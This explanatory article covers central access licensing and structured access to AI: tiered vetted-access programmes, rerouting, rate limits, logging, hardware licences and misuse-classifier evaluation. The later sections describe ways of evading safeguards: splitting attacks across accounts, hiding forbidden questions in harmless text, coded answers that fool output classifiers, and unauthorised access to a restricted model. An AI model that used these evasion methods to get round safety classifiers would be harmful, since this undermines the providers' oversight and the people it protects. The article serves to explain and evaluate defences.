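# Central access licensing: offering powerful AI through controlled access instead of open release

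## What is central access licensing?

Central access licensing is a way of offering artificial intelligence (AI) in which people use a system remotely, under terms and conditions, while the provider keeps the software. It lies between publishing a system for anyone to copy and keeping it secret. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) named the idea in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how to prevent criminals, terrorists and hostile governments from using AI to do harm. Most AI researchers at the time published freely, often with their code. Brundage and colleagues valued this openness but pointed out that it also gave attackers new capabilities. They listed several ways to be less open in selected cases, including central access licensing, which they suggested as a subject for research but did not recommend.

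Brundage and colleagues described central access licensing in little more than a page of an appendix. Users access a capability hosted in a central location, such as a set of secure, linked data centres, but never receive the underlying code. Companies already sold image recognition this way for commercial reasons, and Brundage and colleagues asked whether the same arrangement could serve security. A provider can limit the speed of use, which obstructs attacks that depend on volume. It can also forbid malicious use in its terms, which gives it clear legal recourse against a customer who breaks them. Finally, it can make abuse less profitable. Brundage and colleagues cited old proposals to make spam unprofitable by requiring a small computation for every email, and suggested that comparable constraints could do the same to automated spear phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to each victim),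 though they noted that the email scheme had critics.

The report acknowledged several weaknesses. A determined user might reconstruct the hidden model by sending it many queries and studying the answers, which is known as model extraction. Restrictions meant to stop bad actors also keep the technology from well-intentioned researchers. And if a few organisations run the important AI services, those organisations, or rogue employees inside them, become a danger themselves, for instance by planting hidden "backdoors" in models that customers rely on. Some workshop participants thought concentration of power was the biggest threat from AI. This was the most serious objection to the proposal, but the report left it largely unexamined because it dealt only with direct malicious use.

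The same appendix describes two related ideas. In pre-publication risk assessment, researchers estimate what would happen if a capability became widely available, then decide how much to reveal, from a vague description up to a trained model with tutorials. Sharing regimes pass sensitive information to a limited group of trusted organisations, which might have to show good security routines or accept inspections. Both ideas concern who may have information, whereas central access licensing lets strangers use a capability without the information behind it. A developer could combine all three, and the appendix notes that they overlap.

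### A file that people can copy, a tool that a provider can lend

Central access licensing works only because people can use a modern AI model without having a copy of it. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it, alter it and pass it on. A sufficiently powerful computer can use the weights to do tasks such as writing essays or sorting images. If the provider runs the model on its own machines, users can send requests and receive answers over the internet without having the file. People do this through a website or an app, and a customer's software does it through an application programming interface (API), a channel for sending requests to the model. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, compared such access to a keycard that opens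 certain rooms of a building.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. This lets users keep sensitive data on their own machines, adapt the model to a neglected language, or study its flaws without asking permission. But release is irreversible. A developer who hosts a model can watch for abuse, limit the rate of requests, cut off a customer, repair a safeguard, or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer loses all these powers over any downloaded copy.

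Several options lie between secrecy and full publication. The table follows the scheme in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) but merges the two most open levels.

| Option | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | No direct use of the model | Google's Flamingo |
| App or website | Use through one particular application | Midjourney v7 |
| API | Use from within their own software | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
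| API with fine-tuning | The same, plus further training of the model for their own needs | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Open weights | A copy of the model to run and change | Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code | The means to study and rebuild the model, sometimes with restrictions on use | BLOOM, with restrictions |

Everything from the app to the API with fine-tuning is hosted access, because the model stays on computers the provider controls. Central access licensing is hosted access with conditions that serve security as well as business purposes.

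Ranking AI systems on a single scale of openness is a simplification. *Unbundling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, argues that each component of a system has its own degree of openness, so a model may have public weights and secret training data.

An openly released model can be harder to use than a hosted one. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, calculated that running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B locally takes at least eight high-end processors, which cost $200,000 or more, not counting the servers. A small firm that could not afford this can pay for a hosted model by the request. Central access can therefore let more people use a capability while concentrating control over it, which is part of its appeal and part of what its critics dislike.

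### Two meanings of "licence"

In the 2018 proposal, a licence is a private permission from a provider to a user. This usage comes from commercial software. Nobel and colleagues explain that software buyers typically acquired a limited right to run a program under specific conditions, with no right to see its code. AI companies also use the word for other private agreements. In September 2020, OpenAI agreed to license its language model GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020), while other customers continued to use the model through an API.

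Downloadable models also carry licences. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) lists the permissive Apache 2.0 licence for OpenAI's gpt-oss and a "responsible AI" licence for BLOOM. Licence terms are hard to enforce once people have downloaded the model. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites allegations that they were used that way as evidence that legal terms alone give little practical security. A hosting provider can close the account of a customer who breaks its terms, as well as sue.

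The second meaning is a government's permission for a developer to release a model. The 2018 definition doesn't require such permission. The two meanings have become easy to confuse since June 2026, when a US executive order on AI and cybersecurity set up a voluntary scheme for early access to advanced models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's commentary, quotes the order's clause disclaiming any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. Central access licensing is about the terms on which people use a model, not this dispute over who may release one.

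### From withheld files to structured access

The first prominent attempt to limit the spread of a language model used staged release rather than central access licensing. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) described GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word of text from the web. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to fabricate news, impersonate others and produce spam, so it published a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code. In May it released a somewhat larger version to everyone and gave the two largest to selected partners. It released the full model to the public on 5 November.

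According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a news item from that period, two Brown University graduate students with no background in language modelling replicated GPT-2 in August without waiting for OpenAI's release, and OpenAI knew of five other groups that had done the same. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse so far, though its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. The lack of strong evidence could mean that the delay helped, that the model was too weak to be worth abusing, or that abuse went unnoticed. OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

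OpenAI decided who received which GPT-2 files and when, but it had no control over how people used them afterward. Shevlane therefore classes GPT-2 as a case of selective disclosure. He adds that releasing smaller versions was an imprecise way to limit misuse, because a smaller model is worse at nearly everything, including the harmless uses.

On 11 June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API instead of releasing the weights. Customers had to apply, and OpenAI reviewed each proposed application before it could go live, asking among other things who the end users would be and how open-ended the product was. It promised to cut off uses such as harassment, spam and astroturfing (faked grassroots campaigns). OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API: sales would pay for its research, the models were too large for most organisations to run, and an API made it easier to respond to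 misuse. Only the third is a security argument. Brundage and colleagues had warned against citing misuse as an excuse for secrecy when the real motive is corporate competitiveness. Both motives were reasons to keep GPT-3's weights private, so the decision alone cannot show how much each counted. Keeping the weights also meant that OpenAI could loosen its conditions without giving up the model. It later dropped the waiting list but continued to review applications and monitor for misuse.

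Shevlane turned this practice into a theory he called structured access, in which users interact with an AI system in a controlled, arm's-length way. Structured access relies on two kinds of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system, for what and how. They can be built into the software or the procedures around it. For example, a developer who does not want a language model to make medical diagnoses could remove medical texts from its training data, or could vet customers and turn away those who want it for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the system, or building their own version, to escape the use controls. Without them, a user who has the weights can retrain the model to do what the developer had ruled out.

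The theory also covers software that runs on the user's own machine. A self-driving car cannot depend on a constant internet connection, so its developer has to install the model in the vehicle and try to protect it, for example by encrypting the weights. Shevlane thought such protection would be difficult and treated cloud services as the standard case.

His main argument against relying on secrecy is that selective disclosure works for facts but not for "how to" knowledge, such as the design of a technology. A state can reveal how many nuclear warheads it has and keep other facts private. But knowledge of a design serves many ends, good and bad, so there is no "sweet spot" at which users know enough for the beneficial uses only. They either know too little to use the technology at all or know enough to use it as they please. A developer also cannot take information back when a danger emerges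 later, and recipients can pass it on to people the developer would have refused.

His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot model that Microsoft researchers trained on conversations from the discussion site Reddit. They published the model in 2019 but left out the code that turns its calculations into sentences, "owing to occasional toxic outputs", as a footnote in *DialoGPT* (2019) puts it. The model could not reply at all without that code, and with it could produce both polite and offensive replies. The code was easy to replace, since the project page, Microsoft's *DialoGPT* (2019), linked to several third-party substitutes, one of them ten lines long. The researchers were not trying very hard to keep people out, because they wanted others to study the offensive outputs. But the paper also mentions an invitation-only demonstration site with toxicity controls, where visitors could talk to the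 chatbot while the filter stayed in place.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but withholding can still delay others from reproducing a model. Brundage and colleagues observed that the less a developer publishes, the more skill and computing power others need to reproduce the result. Replacing DialoGPT's missing code took ten lines, while replacing GPT-2's missing weights took a new training run, and about six months passed before the Brown students had done it. Withholding cannot, however, separate good uses from bad. A provider that hosts a model still has to do that, but it can judge each customer and each request, with more information than a developer has at the moment of publication.

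### What the 2018 authors left open

Brundage and colleagues asked, but did not answer, how effectively a provider can tell that a use is malicious. All the legal terms and account closures depend on this ability. They also asked how a user can tell whether the provider is malicious, a question that has received less attention.

Another question was whether the technological gap was wide enough to stop people without access from developing the capability themselves. The early case of GPT-2 suggested that it was not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) put the lag at only several months. Restricting access would then only delay the spread of a capability, and its value would depend on whom it delays. *Who Does Withholding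 Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a simple mathematical model to show that restriction leaves well-resourced attackers with an advantage in access if they find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do, for example through theft or a foreign release. But opportunistic attackers have few substitutes and would gain almost the full benefit of an open release, so this result does not imply that developers should publish.

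People might object to central access for several reasons. Customers may not want a provider to see their confidential requests. Solaiman and colleagues note that a hosted model can change without notice, which is a nuisance for anyone who has built a product on it. People who fear concentrated power object to central access itself, though Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could decide who gets access instead of companies.

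A more specific complaint from researchers is that much AI research involves examining and changing a model's internals, which an API that returns only text does not allow. The 2018 paper had already raised the question of whether cloud services could be flexible enough for experiments. Shevlane suggested that a researcher could send an analysis program to the developer, who would run it on the model and return the results, or that approved researchers could have deeper access in exchange for a promise of confidentiality. He did not settle how much inspection could be allowed before it revealed enough to rebuild the model.

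## How does a provider control a model that users never hold?

The provider of a hosted model checks each request at several points on its way to the model and back, and can stop it at any of them. For example, a security engineer at a hospital may want to confirm that an update has closed a published flaw in the hospital's software. The surest test is to try the attack, so the engineer asks a model for a program that exploits the flaw. A criminal planning to break into the hospital's systems could send the same request. The provider cannot tell from the text who sent it or why, so it has to find out some other way.

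The table follows the engineer's request from sign-in onwards. The misuse classifier in the fourth row is a program that screens requests or answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous.

| Step | What the provider controls | What it has to know about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Account and identity check | Who can sign in | Who the person is, and whether the account is still in that person's hands |
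| Approved purpose | Which work qualifies for looser restrictions | Employer, type of work, reason for asking |
| Project permissions | Which staff, programs and networks can use the approval | Which part of the organisation sent the request |
| Misuse classifier | Whether the request reaches the model | Only the user's level of access, which sets how strict the screening is |
| Model | What the system can do and how readily it refuses | The level of access again |
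| Output check | Whether the answer reaches the user | The same |
| Logging | What evidence survives | Which requests belong to the same account or group |
| Review | Whether an alarm leads to action | What the user was working on, and with whose permission |
| Suspension | Whether the user can continue | Who is behind the account, so that they cannot return under another name |

Nearly all of these are what Shevlane calls use controls. He thought hosting was especially good for procedural rules, because the developer can enforce a distinction between uses without building it into the software.

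Controls on modification and reproduction are mostly invisible to users. The weights stay on the provider's servers, and the provider decides whether customers may train the model further. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* rules out such fine-tuning on its most permissive cybersecurity tier, where a customer could otherwise use it to remove the remaining refusals. A cap on the number of queries belongs to both groups of controls, since it also slows anyone trying to train a copy on the model's answers.

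### Daybreak

OpenAI's Daybreak programme, formerly Trusted Access for Cyber, gives vetted users models that refuse less than the public versions. It has had two tiers, Blue and Red, since August 2026. The technology news site The Stack reported that Blue is for defensive security work, while Red members can "go on offense", meaning that they attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. OpenAI's current help page describes the access each tier provides.

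| Level | General-purpose models | Specialised cyber models | Intended work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard safeguards on all | None | Secure coding, code review, patching |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna; standard safeguards on Astra and the GPT-6.1 and 6.2 models | None | Malware analysis, incident response, checking reported flaws |
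| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals on all of these | GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval; GPT-5.5-Cyber for existing users only | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development |

A Blue customer must therefore choose between the newest models with ordinary safeguards and slightly older models that refuse fewer requests. OpenAI is working to extend the looser treatment of Astra to Blue.

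The hospital engineer could apply for Blue alone or through the hospital. An individual must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and own a hardware security key, a small physical device that proves at sign-in that the account holder is present. OpenAI then switches off passwords and codes sent by text message or email, so a thief who tricks the engineer into revealing a password can't use it to sign in. However, a user who loses every key and recovery code may never get the account back. Organisations follow a separate procedure, and only they can apply for Red.

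OpenAI also asks about the applicant's security work and considers, among other things, their "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

Reduced refusals are off by default, even after approval. An administrator at the hospital has to turn them on for particular staff or for a particular project, and OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* restricts them to projects for internal use. Since GPT-6.1 Terra, each request must also include the setting for them, or it gets the standard safeguards. Older models gave an approved project the highest tier it was eligible for if a request left the setting out. The new default confines the extra permission to the few requests that need it, so someone who hijacks the hospital's appointment chatbot doesn't get it.

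Even a Red organisation needs separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, and it must send its requests from network addresses on an approved list. This means a stolen access key will not work from the thief's own network.

Daybreak customers may not resell access, pass requests through for others, or build the programme into a product for outside users. They may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. The ban on third-party use protects the earlier checks. Without it, the hospital could lend its access to a contractor's customers, and OpenAI would have vetted the hospital but know nothing about the actual users. Security firms that serve clients have a separate partner programme. According to Cyber Daily, it lets approved firms bring Blue or Red models into their services.

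### One kind of request at three levels

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026), published before the company introduced Blue and Red, shows what such levels mean in practice. It compares ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 for vetted users, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group with stronger verification. It uses two prompts, each answered at two neighbouring levels.

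The first prompt, much like the hospital engineer's request, asked for a working demonstration of a published flaw in web software. At the ordinary level, the system either flagged the conversation or declined and offered substitutes, such as a tool that checks which version of the software is installed. The same model wrote the demonstration for the vetted user.

The second prompt asked the models to run the demonstration against a live internet address. This time the vetted user's model declined and offered to help check systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for the live attack and tried it successfully on a deliberately vulnerable test service.

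OpenAI picked these examples to explain its policy, so they cannot show how consistently the models behave. Neither prompt, as printed, contains any evidence that the user had permission to attack the address, so the more permissive answer relied on what OpenAI had learned about the user beforehand and on its ability to monitor the account afterwards. OpenAI acknowledged that wider access would require more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have authorisation.

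The access levels also differed less in capability than their names suggest. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber, which users needed extra vetting to access, mainly to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be significantly more capable.

### Vetting the person or rerouting the request

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses both approaches. Its Cyber Verification Program resembles Daybreak. It began in spring 2026, around the same time as Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave an unreleased model to selected defenders. The program had one level of access at first and has had three since October: Defense Access for security teams and individual researchers, Red Team Access for organisations that test systems by attacking them, and Specialized Access for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic still forbids extortion,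 denial-of-service attacks and several other activities at every level.

The programme limits the number of people as well as the type of work. A Red Team organisation can have up to 75 approved users and a Specialized one up to 25. On Anthropic's developer platform, every administrator of the organisation counts towards the limit, and an organisation that exceeds it loses access to the programme in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. A small group is easier to monitor, and each additional user is another person an attacker could bribe or deceive.

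Anthropic is also more specific than OpenAI about the evidence applicants need. A penetration-testing firm, which breaks into clients' systems at their request, can offer a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past year. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. It aims to decide within two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access. It sets no target for Specialized Access, where it reviews each organisation with the US government.

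Anthropic can refuse an honest applicant with a real need. One ground for refusal is the risk that someone could compel the organisation to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. In both cases it must judge where a capability might end up, which an identity check cannot establish.

When approved firms use the model on behalf of clients, Anthropic tries to keep those clients from accessing it directly. In a managed service, the firm's own staff run the model and review the finished work before delivering it. In a "constrained product", clients use a tool built on the model but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. The provider needs to know less about the people using such a product when its function is narrower. Shevlane had described an earlier, simpler version, a GPT-3 chatbot whose developer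 wraps every question in a template with an instruction to answer only questions about mathematics.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, and users need no vetting to access it. Alongside it, Anthropic offered a small group of defenders Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. When Fable's classifiers detect a request on a sensitive topic, a weaker model answers it. At launch this was Claude Opus 4.8, and the switch occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. If the hospital engineer asked Fable for an exploit, the request would go to Opus, which has its own safeguards and might refuse.

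Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that, in the current version, Opus 4.8 receives requests about offensive hacking. The newer Opus 5 receives a large share of requests about biology and a narrow set about developing advanced language models. Neither model answers attempts to extract Fable's reasoning. The classifiers read everything Fable reads, including files and search results, so a document can trigger the switch even if the user's question is harmless.

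Rerouting flagged requests to a weaker model makes false alarms less disruptive. A student whose innocent biology question the classifier wrongly flags gets a somewhat worse answer instead of a refusal, so the provider can use a broader filter. But rerouting protects the public only if the weaker model lacks the dangerous skill or refuses to use it, and professionals lose the stronger model in the field where they need it. Anthropic advises against using Fable for professional biology research for now.

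The 2018 proposal also left open whether users can trust the provider. Fable initially had a covert restriction on AI research, which Anthropic abandoned after what Fortune (2026) described as a major backlash from researchers, developers and policy experts. The Claude apps now show a notice each time they switch models and a label showing which model answered. Customers still have to take Anthropic's word for this, because they cannot inspect a model that runs on someone else's computers.

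### What a limit on volume can do

Rate limits cap how much an account can use in a given period. Suppose a provider allows 1,000 requests per account per day, and a fraudster needs one request for each tailored phishing message. Generating a million messages would then take one account almost three years, or a thousand accounts one day. To work faster, the fraudster needs more accounts, which identity checks make harder to get. If each request could return ten messages, a hundred accounts could generate the million in a day, so a provider has to limit the amount of text as well as the number of requests. OpenAI limits both, although it gives fair and reliable service as the reason.

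Someone can do some kinds of harm with very little use of a model. If five good answers are enough to help someone build a weapon, those answers use 0.5% of one account's daily allowance. Any usage limit strict enough to prevent this would be too strict for normal customers, so the provider has to rely on vetting and classifiers.

Prices have the same weakness. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. If each phishing message takes 500 tokens of instructions and 300 tokens of text, it costs two cents, and a million messages cost $20,000. If one recipient in 10,000 falls for the message, the fraudster has 100 victims and must take $200 from each to cover the bill. That would rule out the crudest spam but leave plenty of profitable fraud. Price is even less of a barrier to someone who needs only a few answers,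 since five of the same length cost ten cents.

The 2018 report draws a parallel with requiring a small computation for every email, but Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton argued in 2004 that no amount of computation would work. Spammers could steal computing time from other people's badly protected machines, and data from a large internet provider indicated that requiring enough computation to stop them would also prevent many legitimate senders from sending email as usual.

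An AI provider can avoid part of this objection because it knows its customers and can give a hospital a higher limit than a stranger. Theft is harder to avoid. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse the company has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers. A thief with such an account spends the victim's money and usage allowance, and may also gain the victim's approvals. Rate limits and prices therefore depend heavily on protections against account theft, such as hardware keys and lists of approved network addresses.

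Anthropic has also begun charging customers for some requests that trigger its safeguards, to disrupt coordinated attacks on them. The charge applies when a Fable classifier blocks a request about biology or advanced AI development before any answer appears, or detects an attempt at distillation (training another model on Fable's answers). Anthropic does not charge for hacking requests blocked before an answer appears, because its classifier is wrong more often on those. At Fable 5's launch prices, trying 500 versions of a forbidden request, each 1,000 tokens long, would cost only $5, so the charge matters mainly against very large campaigns.

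### Logs, review and suspension

Those 500 attempts might look harmless one at a time. A provider needs logs to see that they belong together, or that one attack has been split across ten accounts. Many business customers had agreements for zero data retention, under which the provider stores neither requests nor answers. In June 2026, Anthropic ended zero data retention for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, and required these customers to accept storage for 30 days.

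Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes the protections that came with the rule. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system has flagged them, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records every viewing. Anthropic automatically deletes the conversations after 30 days unless a flag or a legal duty requires longer storage.

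Banks, hospitals and law firms often cannot let a supplier hold such data, however well it is protected. OpenAI and Anthropic have since designed systems that look for patterns without letting their own staff read the content. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which the customer keeps the records on its own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated checks compare related requests and send OpenAI the category and severity of any problem. OpenAI can act on this information, and a customer who disagrees can appeal and choose to show the underlying records. Projects that use GPT-6 Cyber without data retention must set this system up first.

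Anthropic's equivalent, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, also lets customers store the records in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send alerts to the customer's staff for review. This suits a hospital whose access key has been stolen or whose employee is misusing the model, because the hospital wants to stop the abuse. It offers less protection when the organisation itself is the abuser, so vetting customers beforehand matters more. The Cyber Verification Program, where the potential for harm is greater, requires human review of alerts by default, though organisations with an exemption from data retention can use it without storing data.

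The last step is to suspend access. Anthropic can limit or end a customer's participation in the Cyber Verification Program at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A provider can also suspend access for all users at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 soon after their launch. Fable 5 later returned with a new classifier for hacking requests. But suspension only stops future requests, so an attacker who has already received a working exploit keeps it.

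### Why the same controls are weaker on a user's own machine

All these controls depend on requests coming to the provider's computers. If the hospital ran the model on its own server, the provider couldn't check sign-ins or monitor traffic, and the hospital's technicians could remove any filter supplied with the software.

Shevlane reviewed several partial remedies. A developer can require a licence key that expires, which restores some power to revoke access. Researchers have built models so sensitive to changes in their weights that retraining ruins them. Others have encrypted the weights by training a model to perform well only when it receives a secret key, which a protected chip can store. A copied file is then much less useful without the key. But a legitimate customer must have everything needed to run the model, and a determined one can study or tamper with equipment in their own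 building for as long as they like. Even if the encryption holds, it doesn't limit what people with the key ask the model to do.

A more ambitious proposal puts the control into the processor. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that work at full capacity only with a valid digital licence. Here a licence is a code that the chip reads. Each one permits a certain amount of computation, which a meter on the chip tracks, for instance by counting clock cycles. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until its owner obtains another licence. Intel already sells similar licences, which unlock certain functions of its processors.

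The issuer signs each licence cryptographically, and the chip checks the signature so that the owner cannot forge a licence. A serial number that rises with every licence stops the owner from reusing an old one, and a device number stops them from using one licence on many chips. The owner might still tamper with the meter or with the mechanism that slows the chip. Chip security has traditionally protected owners against outsiders, but here the potential attacker is the owner, who physically holds the device. O'Gara and colleagues consider strong protection against tampering essential and think it still needs extensive research.

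Even a tamper-proof licence would be a crude substitute for hosted access. A meter can measure how hard a chip is working, and perhaps distinguish the training of a large model from other tasks, but it cannot distinguish a phishing message from a harmless one. Like a rate limit, it does not prevent harms that need only a few answers. The proposal also concerns high-performance AI chips, so it would not apply to a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

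## How well can a provider tell harmful use from legitimate use?

Unlike a meter on a chip, a hosting provider can read each request, but the wording often does not reveal the sender's intent. Providers have become fairly good at recognising dangerous subjects but are much worse at identifying which users are dangerous.

A hospital engineer and a criminal can send the same request and need the same answer. Attackers can also divide a project into parts that look harmless. Someone who has broken into a network may want a list of its machines, a script that logs in to many computers at once, and a way to compress a large folder for transfer. IT staff ask for all of these in an ordinary week. If the attacker sends each request from a different account, the provider has even less evidence of what the requests are for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations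 the company disrupted, treats help throughout an attack as a greater risk than the mass production of exploits, because such help lets attackers work faster and against more targets with fewer resources.

### A few attackers among millions of users

Attackers are rare, so even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a service has 10 million users, of whom 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It flags 95 attackers and about 50,000 innocent people, so only about 0.2% of its flags are correct.

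By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a flagged user is malicious equal the odds before the flag, multiplied by the catch rate divided by the false-alarm rate. Here the multiplier is 95 ÷ 0.5, or 190. A flag is therefore strong evidence, but the odds start at about 1 to 100,000. For half the flags to be right, the classifier could flag only about one in 105,000 innocent users.

The harm from false flags depends on how the provider responds to them. Closing every flagged account would shut out more than 500 innocent people for each attacker. Rerouting their requests to a weaker model would harm them far less.

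A second test helps if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a second classifier checks everyone the first one flagged, and it is equally accurate but makes independent errors. About 250 innocent users and 90 attackers would still be flagged, so 27% of the flags would be correct. In practice the errors overlap, because vocabulary that gets a vaccine researcher flagged by one classifier will probably get them flagged by the next.

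### What vetting adds

Checks on identity and purpose work by dividing users into groups. Most of the 10 million never want help with hacking. Suppose 20,000 do, including all 100 attackers, and the provider offers that help only to people it has vetted. If vetting turns away 90 of the attackers and approves everyone else, the classifier has to find 10 attackers among 19,910 people.

| Who is screened | Attackers among them | Innocent users flagged | Attackers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
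|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 million users | 100 | 50,000 | 95 | 0.2% |
| The same users, two independent tests | 100 | 250 | 90 | 27% |
| Vetted users, original test | 10 | 100 | 9 or 10 | 9% |
| Vetted users, test wrongly flags 10% of honest ones | 10 | 1,990 | 9 or 10 | 0.5% |

A small team could review all of the roughly 110 flags in the third row by hand. The fourth row is probably more realistic, since the daily work of honest security professionals looks like an attack. A classifier for this group has to look for narrower signs of misuse. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI allowed its vetted users to analyse malware and test patches, but still blocked credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on third-party systems.

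The larger benefit is to the publicly available service. Once honest professionals have separate access, the provider can block all requests about hacking from everyone else, including the 90 rejected attackers, without guessing who is malicious. The filter only has to recognise that a request is about hacking.

Vetting can also fail. Someone who steals an approved user's credentials gets that user's access, though hardware keys like those Daybreak requires make this harder. Applicants can lie about their purpose, and someone with a real security job and a clean record may still intend harm. Insiders are even harder to catch, because their identity, employer and access may all be genuine.

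The best-documented case of unauthorised access to a restricted model apparently involved an insider. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited it to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Two weeks later, SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a small group from a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. Bloomberg's source supplied screenshots and a live demonstration. Fortune (2026) reported that one member worked for a contractor to Anthropic and that the group guessed where to find the model using information from an earlier leak at another company.

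Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems. The Next Web reported that the company had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. The group reportedly did not use Mythos for cyberattacks, so a misuse classifier would have had little to detect. The failure was in controlling who could reach the model. Bloomberg reported that the group still had access when the story appeared, which suggests that two weeks of regular use had not led Anthropic to cut off its access.

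### What misuse classifiers have achieved in tests

Anthropic has published unusually detailed measurements of the classifiers that guard its models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It trains them on artificial examples generated from a written set of rules, called a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports a test of an early version on 5,000 real conversations. The classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

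That design used one classifier to read requests and another to read answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found two weaknesses in it. Attackers could scatter a forbidden question through a longer, harmless text, or have the model answer in coded language that looked innocent to the second classifier, which had not seen the question. Both methods also made the model perform worse. On a test of difficult science questions, one model's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one such attack and to 32% under another. But the gap between those scores suggested that attackers could find methods that reduced accuracy less.

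Cunningham and colleagues responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. It was harder to fool but took 50% more computing to run. To reduce this, they put a small classifier in front of a larger one, so that the larger one read only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the first check was a probe, a simple formula applied to the calculations the model already makes as it writes. The probe added almost no computing and passed about 5.5% of real traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combined the two scores to decide whether to block the answer.

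The researchers paid outside testers to break each version. They counted an attack as high-risk if it drew answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Real requests refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
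| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then large | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The last system saves a lot of computing, but the evidence that it is also the hardest to break is weaker. At the previous system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.7 high-risk attacks on average, and almost half the time there would have been one or none by chance.

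The fall in refusals is also smaller than it appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but the earlier figure is a percentage of conversations and theirs is a percentage of individual requests. When they measured the older design themselves, it refused 0.073% of requests.

Nobody knows how many real attackers got through, so none of these figures is a miss rate like the 5% in the example above. The nearest equivalent comes from a test on about 7,000 stored exchanges in which testers had tried to extract weapons information. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the best probe on its own, and combining it with a separate classifier lowered the rate further. But those testers had not been trying to beat this probe, and a real attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, 50 attempts would give about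 an even chance of at least one success. However, the failed attempts would appear together in the provider's logs.

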